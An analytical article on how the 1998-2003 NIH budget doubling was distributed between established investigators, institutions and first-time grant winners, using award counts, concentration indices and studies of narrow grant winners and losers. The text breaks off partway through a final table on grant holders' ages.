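# Who receives the money when research funding surges: established investigators, leading institutions and newcomers

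## How NIH grants work and how concentration is measured

A funding surge is a rapid, deliberate increase in the money available to a scientific field or to the agency that funds it. The new money can bring in people who had no grant before, or it can enlarge existing laboratories and institutions. Much of the evidence on which of the two happens comes from one episode, the doubling of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) budget from 1998 to 2003. Some records support the popular view that the doubling mostly benefited scientists who already had grants, and others do not. They disagree partly because people count different things and call them by the same name.

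NIH is the world's largest public funder of biomedical research. It has 27 institutes and centers, most of which make grants in their own field, and 80 to 85% of its budget goes to research outside NIH, according to its guide for new applicants. Between 1998 and 2003, that budget rose from about $14 billion to about $27 billion. Research costs also rose in those years. In *Be Careful What You Wish For*, a 2008 article in the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*, the economists Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen adjusted for this with a price index for biomedical research and found a real increase of 66%. The growth then stopped, and by 2007 real spending had fallen by 10.9% on the same index.

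### From application to renewal

Formally, the applicant is an organisation, usually a university or a hospital. It names a principal investigator (PI), the scientist who will direct the project and in most cases heads a laboratory. Most research applications start from the scientist's own idea rather than a call on a set topic, and NIH takes them in three rounds a year. Under the grants policy statement in force during the doubling (NIH 2001), each application went to the Center for Scientific Review, where officers assigned it to an institute that might fund it and a panel of scientists who would judge it.

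These panels are called study sections. *Bridges to Independence* (2005), a National Research Council report that NIH requested on the difficulties of new investigators, describes how the sections worked just after the doubling. Each had up to 20 members, most of them from outside the federal government. A few members wrote critiques in advance. The section then discussed and scored about half of the applications, on a scale from 100 (best) to 500, and left the rest unscored as uncompetitive. Next, an advisory council of scientists and laypeople at the institute weighed the scores against the institute's goals and resources. According to NHGRI's *Grant Review Process*, a guide from NIH's genome institute, the council's approval only makes an application eligible for funding, and the institute's staff still decide whether to fund it and how much to give.

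About half of the institutes used to set a payline, a cutoff in review rank within which they normally funded applications. Staff could fund special cases beyond the line or pass over an application within it. NIH stopped using paylines in January 2026, and institute directors now consider the scores alongside other factors, including the applicant's career stage and existing NIH funding (NIH, 2025). Paylines were still in use during the surge years.

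According to the timetable NIH had online in 2009, an application took nine or ten months to go from submission to award. Under the 2001 rules, a scientist whose application wasn't funded could revise and resubmit it at most twice within two years. The National Research Council warned that even one resubmission might delay funding by two years. Scientists with another active grant can wait that long, but newcomers usually don't have one.

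When an application succeeds, NIH approves the project for up to five years at a time but funds it year by year. For each later year the PI files a noncompeting continuation, which is not judged against other applications. NIH (2001) made these later payments depend on progress and available funds. Such commitments take up a large part of every budget. If all grants ran for five years and the budget stayed constant, four-fifths of each year's money would go to grants from earlier years, leaving one-fifth open to competition. Studies of a surge therefore often look at competing awards, the grants that scientists won in open competition that year, because totals that include old commitments change more slowly.

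Once the approved years run out, the PI can apply for a renewal, which must compete for funding again. In the review rounds from October 2003 to May 2004, study sections left 17% of R01 renewals unscored, compared with 46% of R01 applications from new investigators. The median scores were 196 and 300, where lower is better. Part of this gap arises because renewals can show results from an existing project. A fairer comparison is between new investigators and established investigators who also proposed new projects. The established group still did better, with a median score of 251 and 37% unscored. It is unclear from the scores whether those scientists wrote better proposals or whether panels trusted names they knew.

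### Why the R01 matters so much

The R01 is NIH's standard multi-year grant for an independent laboratory. Statistics usually group it with a few closely similar types as "R01-equivalent" grants. Smaller grants are easier for beginners to get because they require no preliminary data. At the time of the doubling, the R03 paid $50,000 a year in direct costs for two years, and the R21 paid a total of $275,000 over one or two years. The National Research Council judged such sums generally too small to support a whole laboratory, so beginners who relied on them had to scramble for money from several sources at once.

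An R01 pays for the postdocs, students and supplies a scientist needs to produce results, and very often for part of the scientist's own salary. Even tenured scientists may depend on it for their pay. In 2002, tenure carried no financial guarantee for basic scientists at 30.8% of US medical schools, up from 24.4% in 1999. According to Freeman and Van Reenen, young scientists need an R01 to run a laboratory, and those who don't get one work for a senior researcher or leave research. Winning the grant a second time is often an unwritten condition of tenure.

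When people ask whether a surge let newcomers in, they mostly mean whether newcomers got R01s. The wider category of research project grants (RPGs) includes R01s, small exploratory grants and some very large multi-project grants. A rise in small starter grants would therefore show up as new entrants in the RPG figures but not in the R01 figures.

### Newcomers, their share, and the spread of money

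Three questions hide inside "who got the money?". How many newcomers entered? What share of the awards did they get? And how unequally did NIH divide its money among all recipients, new and old? The answers can point in different directions, and a simple identity helps to show why:

total grant money = number of investigators × grants per investigator × dollars per grant

This is true by definition, so we can't infer causes from it, but it does mean that real budget growth must go to some combination of more investigators, more grants per investigator and larger grants. A 66% real rise could have paid for 66% more investigators if nothing else had changed, but only 37% more if grants per investigator and real dollars per grant had each grown by 10%. According to Freeman and Van Reenen, NIH raised both the number and the average value of its awards during the doubling. When the budget shrank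 in real terms from 2003 to 2006, NIH kept the real value of awards steady and cut the number of new ones by 20%.

A hypothetical funder awards only one-year grants of $400,000 each. In the first year it makes ten awards to ten people, three of them newcomers. Its budget then doubles. All ten scientists win again, five of them win a second grant, and five newcomers get one each.

| | Before | After |
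|---|---|---|
| Total money | $4 million | $8 million |
| Investigators | 10 | 15 |
| Grants per investigator | 1 | 1.33 |
| Dollars per grant | $0.4 million | $0.4 million |
| Newcomers | 3 | 5 |
| Newcomers' share of awards | 30% | 25% |
| Money held by the best-funded fifth | 20% | 30% |

Different rows of this table could support either a favorable or a critical account, and both would be accurate. The number of newcomers rose by two-thirds, but their share of awards fell and the money became more concentrated.

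The identity also does not separate entry from exit. The number of investigators can grow because more people enter or because fewer leave, so an increase does not necessarily mean more newcomers. The National Research Council reports that from 1980 to 1998 new investigators entered the NIH system at an average rate of 11.0% a year, while experienced ones left at 8.4%.

### Top share and the Theil index

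Concentration is the degree to which a small share of recipients receives a large share of the money. The simplest measure is the top share, the percentage of all funds that goes to the best-funded 1% or 10% of recipients. It does not show how the rest is divided among the other recipients.

Economists who want a measure of the whole distribution often use the Theil index:

T = (1/N) × Σ (x/mean) × ln(x/mean)

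Here N is the number of recipients, x is the amount one recipient receives, "mean" is the average amount per recipient, and Σ is the sum over all recipients. When everyone receives the same amount, each x/mean is 1, its logarithm is zero, and T is zero. If one person receives all the money, T reaches its maximum, ln N.

Suppose four investigators have $0.4 million each and a fifth has $2.4 million. The total is $4 million and the mean is $0.8 million. The best-funded fifth, which is one person, holds 2.4/4, or 60%, of the money. For the Theil index, each of the four smaller investigators has half the mean and contributes 0.5 × ln 0.5, about −0.35. The largest has three times the mean and contributes 3 × ln 3, about 3.30. These terms sum to 1.91, and dividing by five gives a T of about 0.38. The index responds most to changes at the top because the largest investigator's term dominates the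 sum.

Unlike a top share of 60%, an index value of 0.38 has no everyday meaning, but researchers can split the index exactly into inequality between groups and inequality within them. Suppose the large laboratory and one of the small ones belong to established investigators, and the other three to newcomers. The established investigators average $1.4 million and the newcomers $0.4 million, a difference that accounts for about 0.18 of the 0.38. The remaining 0.20 comes from the gap between the two established investigators. Closing the gap between the group averages would therefore remove only about half of the inequality.

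Lauer and Roychowdhury (2021), in *Inequalities in the distribution of National Institutes of Health research project grant funding*, applied both measures to NIH's records from 1985 to 2020. They added a third, the standard deviation of the logarithm of funding, which picks up changes among investigators with small or medium amounts of funding. This was useful because the top 1% and the bottom half of investigators both gained share during the doubling, while those in between lost it. The top share alone would not have shown the bottom half's gain.

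### Age, career stage and the people who are missing

A "new" investigator is not necessarily young, though writers on the subject often use the two words interchangeably. While its budget was doubling, NIH counted as new anyone who had never led a project funded by the Public Health Service, of which NIH is part, excluding small grants such as the R03 and R21 and certain early-career awards. Age was not a criterion, so scientists who arrived from another discipline or country counted as new however long their careers. Today NIH also recognises early-stage investigators, who have won no substantial NIH research grant and finished their training within the past ten years.

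Career stage is measured even more loosely. Lauer and Roychowdhury approximate it by age, counting investigators under 46 as early-career, those from 46 to 58 as mid-career, and those over 58 as late-career. A 52-year-old physicist with her first NIH grant is therefore mid-career, although she is a newcomer, and a 41-year-old biologist renewing his R01 is early-career, although he is already established.

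The mismatch matters because the whole profession was ageing. The average age of a new R01 recipient rose from 35.2 in 1970 to 42.9 in 2005. In 2002, PhDs at medical schools were 38 on average when they got their first faculty posts. When careers start later, the share of grants going to scientists under 40 falls even if first-time applicants do as well as before. A chart of awards by age is therefore not enough to tell whether a surge favoured those who already had grants.

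Award data also don't show how many people applied, so a group can receive few grants even if its applicants often succeed. Scientists aged 35 or under received only 3% of grants in 2005, but the National Research Council reported at about the same time, using NIH figures, that applicants of that age had the highest success rate of any age group for new R01s. Many scientists of that age never applied. From 1993 to 2001, the number of US-trained life scientists aged 35 or under grew by 59%, while the number of them in tenure-track posts grew by 6.7%.

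The success rate, which is the number of awards divided by the number of applications reviewed in a year, accounts for some of the people who applied but won nothing. It was roughly 25% during the doubling of NIH's budget and 18.5% in fiscal 2024, according to ACT for NIH's *FY2024 Success Rates for the Eight Largest NIH Institutes* (2025), an advocacy group's summary of NIH figures. Because the rate counts applications rather than scientists, it can change when the same people apply more often. By 2007, successful applicants were submitting about two proposals for each award.

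The inequality measures also leave out unfunded applicants, since Lauer and Roychowdhury's figures cover only funded investigators. In the earlier example, five laboratories had a Theil index of 0.38. If a sixth scientist applied and got nothing, counting her would raise the index to 0.56. Giving her a starter grant of $0.1 million would then lower the index for all six to 0.48. But the award records would not have included her before the grant, so the index calculated from them would rise from 0.38 to 0.48, and the funder would appear to have increased inequality by funding her.

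## Why extra money tends to reach existing grant holders

New money often goes to researchers who already have grants. Panels may favour familiar names, or established scientists may do better work. But a good deal also depends on who keeps applying and how often, which would matter even if every panel were perfectly fair. Award records can't fully show this effect because they omit unfunded applicants.

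### Recognition brings more recognition

In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), the sociologist Robert Merton argued that well-known scientists receive more credit for a contribution than unknown ones do for comparable work. He drew on interviews with Nobel laureates and on scientists' diaries, letters and notebooks. The name comes from a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have. Merton was cautious about money, writing in the abstract only that a version of the effect was "apparently involved" in the concentration of scientific resources and talent.

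Later writers gave money a central role. Katz and Matter (2017), in *On the Biomedical Elite*, describe a loop in which papers help a scientist win grants, grants pay for a larger laboratory, and the larger laboratory produces more papers. A larger laboratory can also follow several lines of research at once, which gives it more chances to produce a result that a prominent journal will publish. Papers in such journals attract more citations, which strengthens the scientist's record when a panel reviews the next grant application.

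*And the award goes to…the Matthew Effect* likens cumulative advantage to compound interest, but compound interest at a single rate leaves everyone's share unchanged. If one laboratory receives $1 million a year, another receives $0.5 million, and funding for both grows by 10% a year, the gap in dollars widens but the larger laboratory still receives two-thirds of the total. If the smaller laboratory's funding grows by only 5% a year, the larger one's share reaches 76% after ten years. Cumulative advantage therefore concentrates money only if past winners apply more often than other researchers, succeed more often per application, or win larger grants.

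Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, expect the effect to be especially strong in grant review. Unlike journal referees, who judge a finished paper, grant reviewers judge work that hasn't been done yet. Funders often ask them to rate the applicant too, using past achievements as a guide.

### Being ready when a call opens

An established laboratory has staff, equipment and preliminary data. It probably also has a proposal or two that narrowly missed funding, which it can revise and resubmit when the budget rises. If it applies at once, it may have new money within a year.

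Newcomers usually can't move so fast. A student who began graduate school when the NIH doubling started was unlikely to be running a laboratory when it ended five years later. The economist Adam Jaffe wrote in *Double research funding?* that the natural response to the doubling was to train more scientists, expand existing laboratories and build new ones. Existing laboratories can expand within months, but training a scientist takes years, so many of the people a surge draws into science may be ready to apply for grants only after the growth has stopped.

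*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* points out that winners also have more resources to devote to further applications. This effect is hard to measure because funders record when an application arrives but not how much of it the laboratory had already written. The idea can still be tested. If readiness matters, established investigators should gain most in the first year or two of a surge and when deadlines are short, and newcomers should catch up if the growth lasts.

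### Surviving a failed renewal

*Shifting Demographics among Research Project Grant Awardees* (Charette, Oh and colleagues, 2016) draws on records of NIH's heart, lung and blood institute to explain how the grant-holding population could grow older without any bias in review. In a scenario similar to the paper's, two scientists each fail to renew a grant. One has no other grant, can no longer pay her own salary, and leaves research, while the other has a second grant and carries on.

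Suppose each renewal has a one-in-three chance of success, independent of the others. An investigator with one grant, which is up for renewal, has a 2/3 chance (about 67%) of losing all grant funding. With two grants up for renewal, the chance of losing both is (2/3)², or 4/9 (about 44%). With three, the chance of losing them all is (2/3)³, or 8/27 (about 30%).

These figures hold only if all of a PI's grants come up for renewal together, every application has the same chance of success, and nobody has other money or a second try. In practice, grants often end in different years, which helps a PI with several grants even more, because she can run her laboratory on one while she resubmits another. But assuming that renewals are independent makes extra grants look safer than they are, because a weak laboratory is likely to fail with all of its renewals. If half of all laboratories renew each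 grant with probability 1/2 and the other half with probability 1/6, the average is still one in three, but the chance that a PI with three grants loses them all rises to about 35%.

Suppose that, under the earlier simple assumptions, 100 PIs have one grant each and another 100 have two, and all 200 are equally good. After one round of renewals, about 33 of the first group and 56 of the second still have a grant. PIs who began with two grants now make up five-eighths of funded PIs, up from half, although every application had the same chance of success.

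However, their share of the money has not changed. They started with 200 of the 300 grants and now hold about 67 of the remaining 100. Their advantage brings them more money only later, when 56 of them are still there to apply for new grants, compared with 33 of the others.

It also depends on how hard renewal is:

| Chance that a renewal succeeds | Loses everything with one grant | With two | With three | Survival with two grants relative to one |
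|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 80% | 64% | 51% | 1.8 times |
| 1 in 3 | 67% | 44% | 30% | 1.67 times |
| 1 in 2 | 50% | 25% | 13% | 1.5 times |

If p is the chance of renewal, the figure in the last column is 2 − p. A surge that raises success rates should therefore weaken this advantage while it lasts, and the fall in success rates afterwards should strengthen it. Charette and colleagues similarly hypothesize that such advantages may have mattered little while budgets doubled every decade and much more once funding stagnated, though they doubt that anyone will ever firmly establish the cause.

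They add that established investigators' laboratories cost more on average, so each established investigator who stays in the system leaves money for fewer of the cheaper laboratories that younger scientists run.

### Salaries paid from grants

Scientists whose salaries depend on grants (called "soft money" at US universities) have much more to lose when a grant ends, so a second grant is useful as insurance even when one would be enough for the science. Suppose a PI has to raise 60% of her salary from grants. If one grant covers the full 60%, a single failed renewal removes most of her income. If two grants cover 30% each and one ends, she can move some of the lost salary to the other, as far as its budget allows.

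Some scientists need this insurance less because their university pays them, for instance through an endowed chair. Charette and colleagues assume that these scientists are mostly older, which would add to the advantage of seniority, but they had no data on this.

Universities have a financial reason to encourage large grant portfolios. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes administrations that have come to depend on indirect costs, which funders add to grants to pay for buildings and administration.

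A surge makes a second grant easier to win, so budget growth may lead to more grants per investigator. But it could also help newcomers, because while grants are plentiful, a university can hire new faculty at little cost to itself and let NIH grants pay much of their salaries. We can't tell from theory alone which effect is larger.

### Or their work may be better

A simpler explanation is that established investigators win grants because they are better at research, which Charette and colleagues call a widely held belief among academic researchers. On this view, a funder is right to give its new money to past winners.

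Most data on who wins grants are consistent with both accounts. Katz and Matter found that NIH investigators who start among the best funded tend to stay there. We would expect this if early money brings later money, but also if the best scientists remain the best. Charette and colleagues point out that NIH applicants of different ages had roughly equal award rates, and infer that younger scientists compete well and that reviewers are not systematically biased towards older ones. The second inference is too strong, because older scientists with weaker proposals and a helpful reputation could have the same award rate as younger ones with stronger proposals and no reputation.

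To tell whether ability or the earlier grant explains later success, we need to compare people of equal ability, some of whom got a grant by luck. The lucky ones should do better in later competitions only if the grant itself is an advantage. It also helps to know whether their research improved, because a grant that leads to better papers would give later panels a good reason to prefer its holder.

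### Just above and just below the line

Bol and colleagues found something close to this experiment in the Netherlands. The national research council awards recent PhDs an early-career grant of €250,000, called a Veni, strictly by evaluation score. Small differences in score near the cutoff are largely due to chance, so the researchers compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers. Economists call this method regression discontinuity.

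| | Narrow winners | Narrow losers |
|---|---|---|
| Later applied for a mid-career grant | 59% | 40% |
| Later won one | 26% | 10% |
| Were full professors in 2018 | 28% | 19% |

Over the next eight years, the narrow winners also received about €180,000 more than the narrow losers from four major Dutch and European grant schemes, not counting the Veni itself. Their total from these schemes was more than twice that of the narrow losers. After four years, the gap had been €40,000. Applicants at other neighbouring ranks, with no funding line between them, did not differ significantly in later funding.

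Merit can't easily explain a jump at exactly that point. The grant also did not make its holders visibly more productive, since publications, citations and the h-index (a combined measure of the two) showed no jump at the line before or after the award. Winners may have benefited from the award's prestige or had more time to write a good second proposal. Bol and colleagues could not separate these possibilities.

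Bol and colleagues attribute a substantial portion of the gap to losers who stopped applying. They don't give a figure, but their percentages allow an estimate. Among all winners, 59% applied to the later competition and 26% won it, so about 44% of their applications succeeded. Among all losers, 40% applied and 10% won, a success rate of 25%. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and kept their own success rate, about 15% of them would have won, which would have closed about 30% of the gap. If the additional applications had instead succeeded at the winners' rate, they would have closed about half of it. Even 30% may be too high if the losers who gave up had weaker prospects than those who tried again. Most of those who gave up had not left academia or moved abroad.

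Both groups in this study were newcomers when it began, so it does not directly compare established investigators with beginners. It is evidence of how one of two similar beginners becomes an established investigator.

### Replications

The effect looks smaller elsewhere. *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* (Traag, Brady and colleagues, 2025) covers 109,624 applications to 14 programmes run by six funders in Europe and Canada. Among all applicants, 26% of those who had won early-career funding later won again, compared with 15% of those who hadn't. Among applicants close to the funding line, the figures were 20% and 18%, and Traag, Brady and colleagues estimate about a 9% chance that the true difference is zero or negative. On these numbers, most of the raw gap comes from differences that existed between applicants before the award. This gives some support to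 the merit explanation, though those differences may not all be differences in ability.

Few of these programmes fund strictly by score, so Traag and colleagues had to estimate the cutoff. They also modelled all the applications statistically, inferring each applicant's quality from citations and review scores. For applicants of average quality, they estimated a 36% chance of applying again within five years after a success and 29% after a failure. Past winners did not get better review scores, and may have got slightly worse ones. Traag and colleagues conclude that the Matthew effect comes mainly from who reapplies, not from reviewers' preference for past winners. The Dutch figures do not support so strong a claim, since narrow winners there also succeeded more often when they applied.

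Results varied widely between funders. Among applicants near the funding cutoff in Luxembourg, 46% of winners and 14% of losers later won funding. Traag and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because the funder encourages follow-up applications. At the Canadian Institutes of Health Research, losers did better than winners, with 50% later winning funding compared with 38%. That agency gives bridge grants to some highly ranked applicants who miss out, which may have kept them in the competition. The researchers followed each applicant within only one funder, so they could not see losers who found money elsewhere and may have overestimated the effect of winning.

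Stavropoulou and Viney (2026), in *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, studied 814 people who reached the final stage of competitions at the UK's Medical Research Council between 2006 and 2016. Winners later received more research income than losers, but overall they published no more and were cited no more. Among women, however, winners did become better cited. The result agrees with the Dutch one, but the design is weaker. The researchers matched winners and losers on recorded characteristics such as age and past publications, instead of comparing people on either side of a cutoff. They also excluded 45 losers who had won an early-career award from another funder. These were probably among the most successful losers, so excluding them may have widened the income gap.

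### Narrow losers who later did better

The main contrary evidence comes from NIH. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) followed 561 junior scientists who narrowly won an R01 and 623 who narrowly missed one, all of whom applied between 1990 and 2005. It found no significant difference between the groups beforehand in publications, citations, institution or seven other characteristics.

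A near miss raised the chance of disappearing from the NIH system for good by about 12.6 percentage points over ten years. The near-miss scientists who stayed received $0.29 million less NIH money per person than the narrow winners in the first five years, but the difference disappeared in the next five. They published about as many papers as the winners, and 16.1% of their papers from the first five years were among the most cited 5% in their field and year, compared with 13.3% for the winners.

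Wang and colleagues suggest that failure taught these scientists something or made them work harder. But failure might also have driven out the less able or less determined, leaving a select group of losers. To test this, they removed winners with poor citation records until both groups had lost the same proportion of members, and the losers still outperformed the winners.

Traag and colleagues doubt that removing the weakest winners makes the groups comparable. It would not if losers reapply only when their recent papers have done well, while winners reapply regardless. In their own data, narrow losers who reapplied had better-cited papers at five years, but not at ten. A reviewer of *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* for the journal *eLife* noted that the five-year result seemed to come from only one of the six funders, the Austrian Science Fund. Selection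 seems the likelier explanation, although the NIH result still holds.

The two sides disagree about citations, but their findings on funding are more alike than they seem. In the NIH study, scientists "disappear" when they neither apply for nor receive another NIH grant, much like the rejected Dutch applicants who did not reapply. After a first rejection, some scientists stop applying to the funder, and those who persist may catch up.

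### Does a surge make any of this stronger?

All of these mechanisms could operate every year, whether or not the budget is rising. If they do, established investigators will receive most of the new money even if the surge doesn't change their advantage. Suppose they normally win 70 of every 100 competing awards and newcomers win the other 30. If a funder doubles the number of awards to 200 and the shares stay the same, established investigators win 140 and newcomers win 60. Established investigators receive 70 of the extra 100 awards, but the number of newcomers who win awards also doubles.

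If a surge strengthened past winners' advantage, the gap between them and others would grow faster in surge years than in ordinary ones. The threshold studies did not test this. Wang and colleagues studied a period that includes the whole NIH doubling, but they pooled those years with the years before and after. Charette and colleagues found that the share of older grant holders rose at about the same pace before, during and after the doubling, which suggests a lasting mechanism more than one the surge set off.

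Extra money for strong institutions does not always make grant funding more concentrated. Germany's Excellence Initiative gave additional funds to selected universities, most of which already held leading or average positions in research. Critics warned that grant money would become more concentrated, but later results contradicted those warnings, according to the literature review in *Field size as a predictor of “excellence”*.

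## Grant records from the NIH doubling: first-time and established investigators

NIH's own counts are the most direct test of the claim that the doubling mostly benefited scientists who already had grants. Money for R01s grew much faster than the number of people winning them. Newcomers won more R01s than before, but their share of the awards fell by about one percentage point or less. That share had fallen much more between 1980 and 1998, before the doubling.

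### Money and people

NIH (2006) published yearly figures on grants, applicants and winners in reply to questions about its budget.

| | 1998 | 2003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on R01-equivalent grants | $5.98 billion | $10.08 billion | +69% |
| Applicants for R01-equivalent grants | 16,898 | 19,964 | +18% |
| People who won a competing R01-equivalent award | 5,812 | 6,905 | +19% |
| Competing R01-equivalent awards | 6,195 | 7,430 | +20% |

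Each year's spending divided by the number of that year's winners rose by 42%. The spending includes payments on grants from earlier years, so money per person may not have risen by that amount.

We can roughly correct for this. The average grant lasts four years, according to NIH's *Statement of Commitment to New Investigators*. So the R01s running in 1998 were about the same as the 23,879 that scientists won from 1995 to 1998, and those running in 2003 were about the same as the 28,257 won from 2000 to 2003. The number rose 18%, close to the growth in the number of winners, so money per running grant did rise by a little over 40%.

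Part of the growth in the average R01 only covered higher research costs. Freeman and Van Reenen report that the doubled NIH budget grew by 66% in real terms, which implies that research prices rose by about 20% over the five years. After adjusting for this inflation, the average R01 grew by about 19% and the number of active R01s by 18%, so NIH split the real growth in R01 funding about equally between larger grants and more grants. If it had kept grants at their 1998 size in real terms, the same money would have paid for nearly a fifth more of them.

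Larger average grants do not necessarily mean that established investigators received more money, because newcomers' grants may also have grown, and NIH's figures do not separate the two groups. NIH also abolished the R29, a grant for new investigators that it counted among the R01 equivalents. If R29s were smaller than ordinary R01s, abolishing them would have raised the average even if ordinary R01s had stayed the same size.

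The size of the increase in award winners also depends on the end year. The number of people winning R01-equivalent awards jumped to 6,548 in 1999, stayed level for two years, fell to 6,357 in 2002 even though the budget was still growing by double digits, and rose again in 2003. From 1998 to 2002, the number of winners grew by only 9%, while R01 spending grew by 56%. In 2005, two years after the budget growth had stopped, there were 6,052 winners, 4% more than in 1998, while R01 spending was 78% higher.

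NIH's spending on all research grants rose by $9.0 billion during the doubling. R01s received $4.1 billion of the increase, and their share of the total fell from 61.0% to 53.5%. Spending on research centres more than doubled. The National Research Council thought newcomers were unlikely to head a centre or even lead a team in a collaboration, so they had little chance of directing this money.

### The newcomers' share of R01s

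In *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) used NIH figures to separate R01-equivalent awards to first-time winners from those to scientists NIH had funded before. The shares in the last row are calculated from their counts.

| | 1980 | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awards to first-time winners | 1,903 | 1,484 | 1,720 | 1,384 |
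| Awards to previously funded scientists | 3,240 | 4,782 | 5,730 | 4,677 |
| First-time winners' share | 37.0% | 23.7% | 23.1% | 22.8% |

The economist Paula Stephan gave slightly lower numbers in slides from 2007, with first-time awards rising from 1,439 to 1,643, or 14%. Dividing her counts by NIH's totals gives a share that fell from 23.2% to 22.1%. By either count, the change in share during the doubling was small compared with the drop of more than 13 points in the previous 18 years.

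Scientists won 1,184 more of these awards in 2003 than in 1998. People with previous NIH funding received 80% of the increase, but they had already been winning 76% of the awards, so the increase only weakly supports the popular view. If newcomers had kept their 1998 share, they would have won 44 more awards in 2003 than they did, or 83 more on Stephan's figures.

Newcomers were also recovering from an earlier low. Garrison and Deschamps (2014), in *NIH research funding and early career physician scientists*, give the number of first-time awards won by physicians and their percentage of all first-time awards. These figures imply a total of about 1,780 first-time awards in 1988 and 1,360 in 1996. By 1998 the total had risen by 6 to 9% from its 1996 level, depending on whose count we use. First-time awards were therefore growing by 3 to 5% a year just before the doubling and by about 3% a year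 during it. Two years is a short baseline, and 1996 was a poor year for R01 awards overall. Even so, some of the increase would probably have happened without the surge, and there were still fewer first-time winners in 2003 than in 1980.

The National Research Council was more pessimistic in 2005, writing that both the number and the percentage of awards to new investigators had declined over the previous several years. This may reflect the drop in R01 winners of all kinds between 2000 and 2002, in the middle of the doubling. Institutes also differed. The National Cancer Institute had supported more new investigators than any other institute in the mid- and late 1990s, but the number it supported fell by more than 15% from 1997 to 2002.

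Some published percentages are much lower. NIH stated that new investigators received about 6% of all R01s throughout the doubling. This agrees with the share of 22 to 24% if the denominator is every R01 running in a given year. The 1,484 first-time awards of 1998 were 6.2% of roughly 23,900 running R01s, and the 1,720 of 2003 were 6.1% of roughly 28,300. The National Academies published an even lower figure, under 4% of NIH research awards in 2002. They probably divided the number of first-time winners by the number of research grants of every kind. NIH was paying for about 47,000 such grants in 2004, and the 1,720 first-time awards of 2003 would be 3.7% of that total.

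Newcomers' share of competing awards is the better measure of whether the surge gave them more access to funding, because grants already running were not open to other applicants.

### More newcomers on small grants

The number of newcomers seems to grow faster when we count all research project grants. According to NIH, the number of people who won one in competition rose by 35% during the doubling, nearly twice the increase for R01-equivalents. Competing awards outside the R01 category more than doubled, from 1,323 to 2,963. Some of these were very large multi-project grants, but Stephan found that the growth in newcomers came mostly through small, short R03 and R21 grants.

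Many new investigators received an R21 as their first NIH award, although NIH had designed it for exploratory projects, not for beginners. Unpublished NIH data in the National Research Council's report suggested that R21 holders who later applied for an R01 were no more successful than applicants without an earlier award. Holders of R03s and of K awards, which support career development, were more successful. The Council suggested that this might be because NIH still treated them as new investigators and gave them special consideration. But NIH treated R21 holders the same way, so this can't explain the difference.

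The R01 counts therefore understate how many people entered the NIH system, and many of these entrants had grants too small to run a laboratory. The number of first-time R01s fell by about a fifth between 2003 and 2006. We might expect it to have risen sharply if the small grants had worked as a first step, but by then the budget was shrinking in real terms, and previously funded scientists lost nearly as much.

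### Freeman and Van Reenen on young researchers

Freeman and Van Reenen argue that a surge can hurt young scientists even if it creates more jobs for them. They treat the number of working scientists like a firm's stock of machines:

K(t) = I(t) + (1 − δ) × K(t−1)

Here K(t) is the number of scientists in year t, I(t) is the number who enter that year, and δ is the proportion who leave. Suppose a field has 1,000 scientists, and 80 newcomers replace the 8% who leave each year. A surge then enlarges the field by 40 people a year until it reaches 1,200. To grow and also replace those who leave, the field needs 120 newcomers in the first year and about 133 in the fifth. Once growth stops, it needs only 96 a year. The field is permanently larger and takes in more newcomers than before the surge, but openings have dropped by more than a quarter in a single year, and graduate schools that expanded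 to supply 133 people a year are now training 37 too many.

After the doubling, NIH's budget fell in real terms. The people the surge had drawn in also took years to start applying for grants. The National Research Council put the gap between a first faculty job and a first R01 at four to seven years, so a scientist hired in 2000 would typically have won a first R01 between 2004 and 2007. Garrison and Deschamps found that the number of physicians without a PhD who were training on NIH's institutional research grants rose by 38% between 1998 and 2003, much faster than the number of first-time R01s. The number of applicants for R01-equivalents rose by 18% during the doubling and by another 13% in the next two years, when fewer awards were available.

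The imbalance was already large before the surge. According to Freeman and Van Reenen, US universities had 0.54 postdocs for each tenured life scientist in 1987 and 0.77 in 1999. During the doubling, the number of postdocs in the biological sciences rose by 18% and the number of senior life-science faculty by 13%. Freeman and Van Reenen expected at most 20 to 30% of the additional postdocs to find academic research posts, whereas about three-quarters of postdocs found academic jobs in the 1970s. They also write that the number of principal investigators barely changed during the doubling, which is hard to reconcile with NIH figures showing a 19% rise in the number of people winning R01-equivalents.

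As a remedy, they propose preferring younger researchers when two proposals are equally good. A research project produces findings that everyone can use, but it also teaches the researcher reusable skills, and a younger researcher has more years left to use them. They add that early support makes science a more attractive career. They had not studied how productivity changes with age, but they suggest that young scientists may be more creative when running their own projects.

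The argument about future use is sound, but it covers only the skills of the person named on the grant. An older investigator who trains several good postdocs on a project may produce as many years of future use as a younger one who works alone. The argument is also about age rather than newcomer status. Freeman and Van Reenen use "younger researchers" to mean those with about 20 years of research ahead of them. This would include a typical first-time R01 winner in his or her early forties, but also many people of the same age on their second or third grant.

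In their 2008 article in Issues in Science and Technology, they conceded that the doubling did not create the problem, which reflected a longer trend, but complained that the doubling did nothing to solve it.

### Checking the age figures

The same article reports that the average age of new R01 recipients rose from 37.3 in the mid-1980s to 42.9 in 2005. Other counts from NIH records are similar. *The Aging of Biomedical Research in the United States* (Matthews, Calhoun and colleagues, 2011) puts the average for first-time recipients at 36 in 1980 and 42 in 2008, and the National Research Council gives 42 for PhDs and 44 for physicians in 2002.

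Much of this increase came before the doubling. NIH (1997) found that the number of first-time applicants stayed about the same between the early 1980s and the early 1990s, while their median age rose from about 35 in 1981 to 39 in 1994. The average age of physicians who won a first R01-equivalent award rose from 38.2 in 1985 to 40.7 in 1993.

The age at first award has been fairly steady for the past two decades. NIH's *Age at First R01-Equivalent Award Remains Stable Since FY21* (2026) gives an average of 43.4 in fiscal 2021 and 43.1 in 2025, with a median of 42 in both years. The comparison with 2005 is rough because NIH has since added more types of grant to its R01 equivalents, some of them for early-career scientists.

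Freeman and Van Reenen's figures for grant holders as a whole are less reliable. They wrote that scientists aged 45 and over received 22% of grants in 1980 and 77% in 2005. NIH's records of competing R01-type awards, which the National Research Council published, have these shares instead:

| | 1980 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 40 or under | 50.4% | 16.9% |
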